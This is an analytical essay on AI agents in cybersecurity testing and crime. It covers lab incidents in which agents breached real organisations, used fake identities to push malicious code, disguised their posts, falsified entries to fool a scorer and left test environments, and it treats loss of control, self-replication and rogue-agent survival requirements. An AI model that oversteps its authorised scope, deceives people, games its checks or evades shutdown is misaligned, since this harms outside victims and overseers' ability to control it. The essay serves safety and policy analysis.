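OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic didn't find it until July. According to Willison (2026), the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

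That is about one run in 23,500, but the rate is weak evidence of the models' tendencies, since most runs may never have given them the opportunity. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models had been wrongly told they were in a simulation without internet access, and that Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments run by third parties. A model that believes it is in a simulation may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. It would then cross a boundary by mistake, whereas many of OpenAI's agents did so knowingly.

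The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models attacked simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm.

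None of these agents escaped from containment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, though, because some agents behaved this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

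AISI also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use. But OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. The maintainer of an outside software project was on neither list. A human tester would treat a stranger who isn't on the list of permitted targets as off limits, and AISI had assumed that a model with safety training would too.

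Independent tests of GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, also found scope violations. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the security vendor Socket, Gooding reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder attacks people by tampering with software they rely on.

OpenAI claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be true, since a model can overstep its limits less often than its predecessor but still do so. OpenAI's training against one kind of overreach may also not have carried over to another. Either way, a good result in one scenario is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next.

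### How do these cases compare with crimes?

The table compares the three incidents that affected real organisations or people with two ransomware cases.

| Case and operator | Goal | What the operator permitted | Supervision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI, a lawful tester) | Measure hacking skill | Attacks on practice targets, using one specified flaw | Staff saw early warnings but let testing continue | Agents broke into a real company but found no general way to cheat the scorer |
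| Claude breaches (Anthropic, a lawful tester) | Measure hacking skill | Attacks inside what the models were told was a simulation | Anthropic found the breaches in a later review | Agents accessed the systems of three real organisations |
| AISI's live-internet runs (a government tester) | Measure hacking skill | Attacks on simulated networks | General security monitoring raised the alarm after about three days | Attempts to deceive real people failed |
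| JADEPUFFER, first attack (apparently criminal) | Apparently a ransom | Unknown, though a person probably chose the victim | Probably little or none | The agent destroyed data that the victim probably couldn't recover by paying |
| Aur0ra (criminal) | A ransom | Break-ins, preferably by quiet methods | The operator read the agent's work and redirected it | Most commands missed their objective on the first attempt |

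The clearest difference is whether the operator chose the target. JADEPUFFER's agent harmed a victim its operator had probably chosen, so the attack is little evidence that the agent would harm anyone its operator hadn't chosen. In the three tests, agents harmed or targeted people the operator had never meant to involve.

Supervision separates the lawful cases from the criminal ones much less clearly. Aur0ra's operator seems to have followed his agent's work more closely than the testers followed theirs.

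The Hugging Face agents also showed more skill than JADEPUFFER's, which got in through a flaw that had been public for more than a year. OpenAI reports that its agents found previously unknown flaws and used them against well-defended systems. It expects attackers to copy and improve on such groups of agents. That is a forecast, but the incident shows that the necessary skill exists.

### Would a criminal's agent treat its scope as an obstacle?

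An agent told to win a hacking task may treat the limits on its methods as another obstacle. The same is probably true of criminal agents, because the conditions that encouraged this behavior are common in crime. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they could reason for longer. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

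A criminal who sends an agent against a well-defended company may also be giving it a task it can't complete within the limits he set. For example, he might tell it to attack only that company because he fears that attacking the hospital next door would draw police attention. If the company and the hospital share a supplier, the agent might go through the supplier and reach the hospital anyway. Some operators also let their agents run for a very large number of steps, such as 100,000 for the agent in Symantec's decoy.

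In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise out-of-scope systems when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products. A criminal who builds his own framework, or uses a model with weakened safeguards, probably loses much of that protection. The 100-fold difference does not necessarily apply to his agents, though, because he could write his own instructions to keep them in scope, and some criminals do set limits.

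Crime investigators should also be careful about trusting an agent's records. At least 7% of the transcripts METR's investigators examined contained false entries that agents had created to test ways of fooling an automatic scorer. All the false entries METR found were small and obvious, and none were aimed at people. But if a criminal's agent did the same, a log recovered from his server might misrepresent what the agent had done to the victim.

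The testers had told these agents to hack, so the incidents don't show that an agent doing harmless work would turn to crime. A partial exception came in May, when one of OpenAI's agents was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't reach some linked files, so it tried to break into an internal system to get online. But the attempt failed, and it happened during a training run in which persistence could earn a reward.

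The percentages don't apply to criminal operations either. Misconfigured limits and impossible tasks increased misbehaviour, while criminals' instructions may contain different errors or no limits at all. Few criminals are likely to run tens of thousands of agents at once on shared infrastructure, as OpenAI did. The operator who attacked Japanese organisations divided the work among 44 agents, so far fewer could influence each other.

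AISI also can't say how far its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A model that suspects it is in a test might do things it wouldn't do elsewhere. This explanation is less plausible for OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack, because the transcripts show that many of them identified the target as a real company outside the exercise.

### Misalignment, poor test design or negligence?

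OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company sees the attack as an alignment problem as much as a security one. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on gaps in monitoring and governance. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled what its agents did. Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products.

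The incidents are unlikely to have been stunts. A government institute and two competing companies would have had to stage incidents that exposed their own poor controls, and at least one of those incidents has led to a lawsuit.

In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. These differences suggest that the behavior depends partly on the model, not just on the test's design. But the other models may have lacked the necessary skill, and the nine Mythos 5 runs aren't independent, because some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind. In OpenAI's follow-up experiments, the same models behaved very differently under different instructions, so an explanation should account for both the model and the test.

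On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). He accuses the company of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, though his argument resembles a charge of negligence. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. No court has ruled on the claims.

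The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. The larger figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. Bonta also cites an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before people stepped in.

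OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had added since July.

The reply is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it doesn't help much on foreseeability, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is hard to call unexpected. Anthropic and AISI disclosed their incidents only after the attack, but OpenAI had its own warnings in May, June and early July, and it concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

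Even if OpenAI is proven to be at fault, its models may also have been misaligned, and California's case partly depends on that misalignment. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions" and "cheat on tasks". A flawed test environment would have been far less dangerous if the agents had reliably stayed within their scope.

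## When does a criminal's agent become a loss-of-control problem?

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran the models that its agents depended on, so it could switch them off once it understood what they were doing. A criminal might lose even that much control. An ordinary crime could lead to loss of control in four steps:

1. The operator directs each move.
2. The operator sets a goal and leaves.
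3. The agent does something the operator would object to.
4. The operator can no longer stop the agent.

What changes from one step to the next is who could end the harm, and whether arresting the operator would do it.

### A fraud that outlasts its operator

In the earlier example of the man who sends fake invoices to small building firms, his agent could start paying for its own computing with the money it steals.

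At the first step, the criminal approves every invoice before the agent sends it. If the police arrest him, nobody approves the next invoice, and the fraud stops that day.

At the second step, the criminal has told the agent to find firms to defraud on its own, and he checks the balance once a week. When the police arrest him, the agent carries on. Its server would normally shut down when his card stopped working, but the agent pays the rent itself. He could still end the fraud by logging in. The police could too if they knew about the agent and had his passwords, so the arrest ends the fraud only if it leads them to the server.

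At the third step, the agent starts billing care homes. The criminal had told it to leave them alone, because a scandal would attract the police, but that instruction is no longer in its working record. He would stop the agent if he knew, and he is the only person with both the passwords and a reason to use them, so arresting him might now make things worse.

At the fourth step, he cooperates from his cell and gives the police every password, but none of them works. The agent has moved to a server it rented itself and keeps a spare copy elsewhere. Now only the server companies, the model's supplier (if there is one) and whoever holds the stolen money can end the fraud. These parties may be in different countries, and each has to find the right account first.

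Most known criminal cases are at the first two steps. The agents that worked through 292 targets without new instructions were at the second, and the agent in Symantec's decoy would have been too. The agent run by Aur0ra's operator reached the third when it guessed passwords too noisily, but he noticed and redirected it. No documented criminal agent has reached the fourth.

The third and fourth steps can also occur separately. The jailed man might be delighted that his agent, though out of his reach, is still earning. On the definition used so far, this would not be loss of control, because the agent must also act against the wishes of those responsible for it. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out wishes and requires that AI systems be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. That definition suits this case better,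 since the care homes lose the same money whether he approves or not.

But the cost condition is hard to meet. If one hosting company can delete the agent in an afternoon, the police have a difficult fraud case but not a loss-of-control problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the same definition because the definition limits the subject to catastrophic risks. By that standard, an agent that outlasts its operator becomes a loss-of-control problem only if it also spreads or defends itself well enough that stopping it would cost society a great deal.

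### What would the agent need?

To survive without its operator, the fraud agent needs five things:

- **A model.** If it uses a commercial one, the supplier can cut it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that the agent already has.
- **Computing.** It has to rent, steal or borrow machines that can run the model, or reach a model running elsewhere.
- **Money.** It has to receive payments and spend them without the operator's help.
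- **Persistence.** It has to keep its goal, records and passwords through crashes and expired accounts.
- **Recovery.** When somebody shuts it down, another copy has to take over.

In 2024 METR proposed a threat model called "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) describes it as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The case for a separate class is that an agent that meets all five requirements can replace whatever it loses, so closing one account or server only slows it down. Once such an agent starts to copy itself, the paper says, there is "no single off switch". An agent that meets only some of the requirements still depends on someone who can cut it off.

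Money may be the easiest of these to get enough of. Air and colleagues estimate that hardware able to run a capable small model rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, the fraud agent would need $1,440 a month, so a single $5,000 invoice would keep it running for more than three months. Spending the money may be harder than stealing it, because cloud companies check their customers' identities. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models could not reliably pass such checks.

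### Can current models do it?

Claims that AI agents can self-replicate go back at least to March 2025, when Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, announced that AI systems had already passed the self-replication "red line". One model copied itself in 70% of attempts. But as Air and colleagues point out, the researchers had given the agent direct access to the target machine. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent could copy itself, but not whether it could gain access to another machine on its own.

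The UK's AI Security Institute breaks replication into smaller tasks, such as passing an identity check or buying computing power. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of its 20 replication tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

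UK AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and it simulates payment companies and cloud providers where possible. A real agent would also have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If an attempt took five steps and each independently worked 60% of the time, only about 8% of attempts would succeed, though an agent that could retry failed steps would do better. UK AISI therefore concludes that a model that fails some of these tasks probably can't replicate, but might still be unable to even if it passes them all.

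Air and colleagues tested the break-in and the copying together in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a server and set up a working copy of a model there in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, did so in 6%. The researchers had Opus 4.6 install an open-weight Qwen model because its own weights are on Anthropic's servers. A criminal who started with Claude would therefore end up with a less capable successor.

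Open-weight models can copy themselves in full, and the best of those tested did so in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, the same model spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction, with no further human involvement.

These results suggest that the difficulty of copying themselves, which held agents back in UK AISI's tests, offers less protection than it did in 2025. But the targets were easy, since each had one simple flaw, no defences and hardware powerful enough to run the model, and the agent was told where to find the target. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle. The tests may also understate what agents can now do, because the newest Claude and GPT models tested came out in February and March 2026, and the agents that attacked Hugging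 Face in July got into much better-defended systems.

UK AISI has seen no model attempt any of this spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a computing cluster. Whether a model would try unprompted matters a great deal for an office assistant, but much less for a criminal's agent, because the criminal can tell it to stay running. The agent might then keep following that order after he has changed his mind.

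No published test covers all of the invented fraud. Air and colleagues' agents didn't have to earn anything, and UK AISI tested earning and copying separately. The five parts have each worked in laboratories, with varying reliability, but nobody has shown them working together against people trying to stop them.

### Worms that got away from their makers

Malware makers were losing control of their programs long before anyone could attach a language model to one. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the American appeal court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to expose weak security and meant the worm to spread unnoticed. He underestimated how often it would reinfect the same machines, and computers around the country crashed. He and a friend arranged for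 an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

Morris therefore went quickly from the second step to the fourth, with a program that had no judgement. He objected to what it was doing but couldn't stop it.

NotPetya, which spread in 2017, is a less certain example. Western governments attributed it to the Russian military. It began in Ukrainian accounting software and caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide, including at companies in Russia. The damage in Russia suggests that it went further than its makers wanted, but they have never explained their aims and may not have cared how far it spread.

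Neither worm could devise new attacks. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading once enough people have patched the flaws it uses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that instead used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine it encountered. They ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time, without intervening. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network.

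Only 44% of individual attacks succeeded, but the worm still spread because other copies kept attacking the machines where earlier attempts had failed. When given published information about three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. A message like Morris's would help less against such a worm, because different copies may be using different flaws.

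The worm is also designed to run its model on computers it has taken over, so its owner pays nothing for each new victim and no AI supplier can stop it by closing an account. In the main experiments, though, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of processors, because they had only 30 and wanted to run several experiments at once. In separate tests, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

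Guan and colleagues planted at least one flaw in every machine and installed no security software, so we can infer little about a defended company from their 62% figure. Language models are also much larger than Morris's worm. The largest one that Air and colleagues copied took up about 119 gigabytes, and defenders can look for a transfer of that size followed by heavy use of an expensive processor. An adaptive worm may therefore be easier to notice at present, though it is harder to stop with a single repair.

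### Where do the mixed cases go?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts criminal activity and cyberattacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The hypothetical fraud would begin as malicious use and end as loss of control. The report acknowledges that an AI system might undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to, but it gives this possibility one paragraph and treats misaligned systems as the more common concern.

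Developers' safety frameworks now give less weight to autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Anthropic's February report lists four catastrophic risks, and the two about autonomy, sabotage inside an organisation and automated research, do not cover a crime by an agent that a customer launched. Anthropic leaves such crimes to its usage policy and the staff who enforce it. That is sensible while the agent runs on Claude, but a ban has no effect on an agent that has switched to an open-weight model.

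Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, which have wider causes, such as agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. He recommends gradual escalation for adversarial cases and automatic cut-offs for accidental ones. An agent that hides because a thief told it to has no aim of its own, but it would resist control as an adversarial system does, and its behaviour matters more in choosing a response than the source of its goal. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system may leave dormant copies that reactivate when the emergency measures end, and a thief's agent could do the same.

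Incident databases are a poor guide here if they record only what an AI system produced. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the OECD's AI incident monitor to chart events involving "content generation", a label that would fit a fake invoice at any of the four steps.

Labelling a case only as misuse or only as loss of control causes practical problems. If the police file the invoice fraud as misuse, they may close the case when the man goes to prison, without looking for the second server. If an AI safety body files it as loss of control, the record may omit the man who launched the agent and any lesson about deterring others. Recording both who started the agent and who could still have stopped it when the harm occurred would avoid most of these problems. The second entry needs a date because the answer can change during a case.

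### Isn't the operator still responsible?

Some would say that none of this calls for a new category, because a person chose to commit a crime and remains responsible for what followed. Morris's case supports this view. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage, but the appeal court ruled that it was enough that he had intended the unauthorised access. By similar reasoning, the fraudster should answer for the care homes, even though he had told his agent to avoid them. Any other rule would reward criminals for knowing as little as possible about what their agents do, and would remove a reason to build in an off switch.

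This account of blame is persuasive, though the law may be less clear than the moral argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes liability for agents' actions as a continuing problem for policymakers, particularly when several agents interact and it is hard to tell when and how something went wrong.

Identifying who is to blame also helps less in stopping the harm at the fourth step. At the first step, arresting the person who deserves punishment ends the harm, so investigators can treat finding the culprit and stopping the harm as one problem. Convicting Morris did not repair the computers, but other people had already removed his worm by then. The fraud agent would still be sending invoices while its operator was on trial, and the court would have no way to stop it even though it had the right person.

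## Do criminal campaigns count as trials of long autonomous operation?

The fraud agent that outlasts its operator is hypothetical, and it would have to work for weeks without help. Guan and colleagues ran their adaptive worm for seven days in a laboratory, but on a network with no security software. Criminals and spies run agents against defended networks, sometimes for days. These campaigns might seem to show that AI systems can sustain a long intrusion without a person. We call this the field-trial inference because it treats the campaigns as field trials.

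In a planned trial, the testers record what they gave the agent, when anyone helped it and how many attempts failed. A criminal has no reason to publish any of this, so investigators have to reconstruct it from the part of the record they can see.

### What would a trial have to show?

An agent that can operate alone for a long time has to do five things:

- It works for a long time without review. What counts is the unattended run, the period in which nobody reviews the agent's steps, and not the time between the first break-in and the last theft.
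- It recovers from errors by noticing that something has failed and finding another way.
- It keeps a memory across sessions, so that it can stop on Monday and resume on Tuesday without losing its goal, its limits or what it has learned.
- It does several jobs in parallel and uses the results together.
- It adapts when defenders respond, for example after they block one of its programs.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes three of the best-documented long operations. GTG-20006 is an espionage operation that the company links to the Russian state. GTG-10007 is a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose state backing is uncertain, and GTG-50014 is a group of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. Only the last is criminal, but all three used Anthropic's models.

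| | GTG-20006 (state-backed) | GTG-10007 (espionage, backing uncertain) | GTG-50014 (criminal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without review | Some scheduled jobs ran with no person involved; length not published | Some work continued while the operators were away; length not published | One theft took about 34 hours; how much of it anyone reviewed is not published |
| Recovery from errors | Agents rebuilt malware until security products stopped flagging it | Agents revised attacks until they worked on a test copy | Agents tried other methods when one failed |
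| Memory across sessions | Not described | Saved targets, passwords, progress and standing instructions | Not described |
| Parallel work | Separate workflows for phishing, malware and stolen data | A lead agent gave jobs to many others | Agents worked on several victims at once |
| Adaptation to defenders | The rebuilding workflow responded to detection | Little described | The group created new logins that would survive a password change |

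GTG-20006 is the best evidence of adaptation. Its agents checked whether security products had flagged the group's malware. If so, they changed and rebuilt it until nothing flagged it and it was ready for live use. The operator stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions behind the workflows. Automating this rework removes a delay that defenders relied on when attackers had to change detected malware by hand.

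But the agents were responding to a single signal, whether a product had flagged a file. That is much easier than noticing that a defender is watching and changing the plan in response. Anthropic also says only that attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders create them "at least in theory". It doesn't say how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, how often they succeeded or how long the workflow ran.

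GTG-10007 is the best evidence of memory and of sustained technical work. One of its workflows searched the software of network equipment for unknown flaws. An agent formed a theory about where a flaw might be, wrote an attack, tried it on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory and revised the attack until it worked. The workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. However, a laboratory copy has no defenders responding to the attack, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences.

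The number of people behind GTG-10007 also matters, because each of them could have been helping the agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* traces the operation to two undergraduates in Hunan, and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says two undergraduates ran the search for flaws. Anthropic describes the students as two members of a larger team. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. A skilled team can give agents much more direction than two students can, so mentioning only the students makes the agents seem more independent than the evidence warrants.

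The criminal case has the clearest duration. In the theft through a software supplier, where agents did nearly all the work, one of the GTG-50014 affiliates took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies. These tokens give access to accounts without a password. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, adds that the attackers told Claude to keep trying other tactics whenever one failed. The agents were therefore following an order when they persisted, and we can't infer that they would have persisted without one.

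### Long schedules and long chains of decisions

Suppose a program copies a victim's new emails once an hour for six weeks. It runs about 1,000 times, but each run takes a minute and starts afresh, so a failure in one run doesn't affect the next. Now suppose an agent spends six hours getting from a stolen password to a company's payroll, in 30 steps that each depend on the one before. The agent has done something much harder than the email program, even though it operated for far less time.

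If every step works 95% of the time, 30 separate one-step jobs will produce 28 or 29 successes on average, but a chain of 30 dependent steps with no retries will reach the end only 21% of the time. An agent on a long chain therefore has to notice and correct its mistakes, which a scheduled program rarely needs to do.

Much of the activity that seems to run longest is scheduled. GTG-20006, for example, used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access, and ordinary software has run jobs like these for decades. GTG-10007 had thirteen agents that collected material on a schedule with no person involved, while a separate process summarised and scored it. But the agents were downloading public documents, such as American military contract notices, so this wasn't an intrusion.

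One GTG-50014 affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords that programmers had left inside. The search was large and ran in parallel, but a conventional scanning tool carried it out. Google also tracked an operator it hasn't identified, who used a modified public framework to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. According to Business Standard, this lasted from late August to early October 2026. A model probably made more of the choices in this second campaign, but the six weeks of scanning could still have consisted of thousands of short, separate jobs.

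The rebuilding workflow falls somewhere in between. Each round starts from the malware that the previous round produced, but the check at the end of each round catches a bad version before the next one builds on it, so mistakes don't accumulate. Even if the workflow ran for months, it would show that the check was reliable, not that an agent could follow a plan for that long.

The 34-hour theft is harder to classify. The agents took about one set of tokens a minute, and Anthropic says the tokens came from a store of login sessions, which suggests bulk copying. The agents might have spent an hour working out how to reach the store and then left a script running for 33, which would be evidence of only an hour of skilled work. Or they might have met a new obstacle every hour and found a way past it, which would be good evidence of long autonomous operation.

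A shorter attack can be more impressive than a longer one. Another GTG-50014 intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated criminal whose agents collected thousands of other people's login details in that time. As agents get faster, elapsed time becomes a worse guide to how much they can do alone, which is why time-horizon tests measure a task by how long a skilled person would take to do it.

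### How much should one report change our minds?

In this example, which uses invented numbers, we start out 30% confident that the models available to criminals can sustain an intrusion for several days with nobody reviewing or steering them. Then a company reports a multi-day intrusion in which agents seem to have worked alone. We think such a report is 60% likely to appear if the models can do this, and 10% likely if they can't.

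In 1,000 situations like ours, the claim would be true in 300, and a report would appear in 180 of those. It would be false in the other 700, and a report would appear in 70 of those. The claim would be true in 180 of the 250 situations with a report, so a report should raise our confidence from 0.3 to 0.72.

The 10% may be too low, because a person may have helped in ways the company couldn't see, such as by fixing a tool between sessions. If hidden help is common, a report like this might be 40% likely to appear even when the claim is false. Then 280 of the 700 situations where the claim is false produce a report. The claim is true in only 180 of the 460 situations that produce one, so our confidence rises to just 0.39.

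| | Chance of a report if the claim is true | Chance of a report if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden help is rare | 60% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Hidden help is common | 60% | 40% | 0.39 |

The three operations are closer to the second row for this claim, because Anthropic could see only what the operators did with Claude. Anthropic also describes the agents as doing "nearly all" of the work, so people could have done some of it. A person who contributed five minutes in 34 hours may have supplied the one idea that got the agents unstuck.

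Hidden human help matters much less for a weaker claim, that agents can do most of the labour in an intrusion lasting more than a day, because a person's occasional suggestions wouldn't make that claim false. The same report can therefore justify a large change of mind about how much of the labour agents can do, but only a small one about how independently they can work.

Counting a report again each time a newspaper covers it would also be a mistake. Fortune and CyberScoop both got the figure of 34 hours from the same document. Someone who treated the original and the two articles as three independent reports, each with the favourable figures of 60% and 10%, would end up 99% confident.

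The starting figure of 0.3 is too low for the most advanced models, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days. If we start at 0.9 because of that incident, a criminal case raises our confidence only to 0.93 when hidden help is common. So criminal campaigns now add little to what we know about these models.

We can still learn from criminal campaigns about the systems that criminals get. OpenAI's agents worked without its usual filters, and most ran on an unreleased model. In the intrusions that Anthropic describes, the operators used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the more advanced Fable or Mythos. So someone could reasonably be nearly certain about what an AI company's own agents can do and much less certain about what a criminal's agents can do. The invented 0.3 represents this case.

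### Four objections

**Investigators may miss the failures.** If an agent completes one in 200 attacks and its operator sends it against 1,000 organisations, about five attacks will succeed. An investigator who finds only those five will see five long intrusions and no failures, and so may think the agent is far more reliable than it is.

Some failures do get published. Anthropic counted 42 targets in the French-speaking hacktivist's campaign and found that he had got into at least 14. The criminal GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. But these counts don't include the times an agent got lost on the way to a target it eventually reached.

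Unseen failures don't make the crime less serious, because the five victims have lost their data however many other attacks failed. Those failures matter far more when judging whether an agent could survive alone. A gang can continue after 995 failures, but a self-funding agent may be unable to continue after one, such as the loss of its only server.

**The targets were weak.** Anthropic says the attacks were familiar ones that relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Similarly, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues". An agent that starts with a working password meets fewer obstacles, so the campaign is a poor test of its ability to recover and adapt.

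The weakness of the targets is a good objection to treating the campaigns as tests of skill. It matters less for what they suggest about endurance, because an agent can lose track of its goal on an easy network as well as on a hard one. Most intruders also attack weak targets, so a campaign against them is a realistic trial of ordinary crime. And not all the targets were weak. The hacktivist found a previously undocumented flaw in website software and used it against at least four victims, and GTG-10007 found unknown flaws in a major security product, though it confirmed them only in its laboratory.

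Companies publish their most notable cases, as Anthropic itself says. One reply is that this selection matters less for claims about what agents can do than for claims about what they usually do. A single genuine case of a model sustaining an intrusion for days would prove that it is possible, even if the company had searched 1,000 unremarkable cases to find it.

That reply works only if the case is genuine, and reviewing more cases makes a false one more likely to turn up. Suppose a company reviews 100 operations that people were secretly steering, and each has a 1% chance of looking unattended. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Even if the company were 95% certain to find a convincing case when models really could run operations unattended, its report would raise our confidence that they can from 0.3 to only 0.39, the same as when hidden help is common. If better checking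 cut the chance of a misreading to 0.1% per operation, the same search would raise it to 0.81. So the accuracy of the investigation matters more than the number of cases reviewed.

A broader sample helps show how typical these cases are. Few of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied had used AI even to spread through a victim's network. Long unattended intrusions are presumably rarer still, at least among the users the company caught.

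**A criminal chose the goal.** If an agent steals for 34 hours because someone told it to, that is no reason to think it would steal without being told to. We accept this objection, so we treat the campaigns as evidence of capability only.

The capability is still relevant despite this objection, because an agent needs the same memory, persistence and ability to recover whether its harmful goal comes from a thief, a badly worded instruction or a fault in its training. If criminal campaigns showed that agents could operate for a week without human help, we would have one less reason to expect an agent with a harmful goal from any source to fail on its own. The campaigns wouldn't show how likely an agent is to acquire such a goal.

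### What should companies disclose?

Three kinds of figures would make these incidents much better evidence, and AI companies could publish them without revealing how any attack worked.

The first is the length of unattended runs. A company can estimate this by measuring the time between the operator's messages. The measure is imperfect, because an operator can read an agent's work without typing, and a framework can send automatic messages that look like the operator's. Even so, it would show whether the 34-hour theft was one long run or many short ones. The company should publish the typical run as well as the longest, since the longest may be unusual, for example because the operator fell asleep.

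The company should also report the operator's interventions and what each one was for. An operator who types "continue" contributes almost nothing, while one who tells the agent to give up on a server and try the supplier instead makes one of the most important decisions of the campaign. These details would also help analysts estimate the decision share.

Companies should also publish failed attempts, including runs that the operator abandoned and runs in which the agent reported a success that never happened. Nobody can calculate how reliable a system like exploit_agent is without knowing both how often it succeeded and how many attempts it made.

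A useful entry could be short. With invented figures, a company might report that an operation involved 60 runs, that the typical run lasted 40 minutes and the longest 11 hours, that the operator changed the plan 19 times, and that 45 runs achieved nothing. The company should also list the steps that ordinary software carried out, so that readers don't mistake a long download for a long chain of decisions.

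Investigators have good reasons to keep some things secret. Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he couldn't reveal all the evidence that connected GTG-1002 to China, and publishing it might have taught the group how to hide better. Publishing the number of runs and interventions would carry much less of this risk. It might encourage some criminals by confirming that agents can work unattended, but public reports already describe this in far more dramatic terms.

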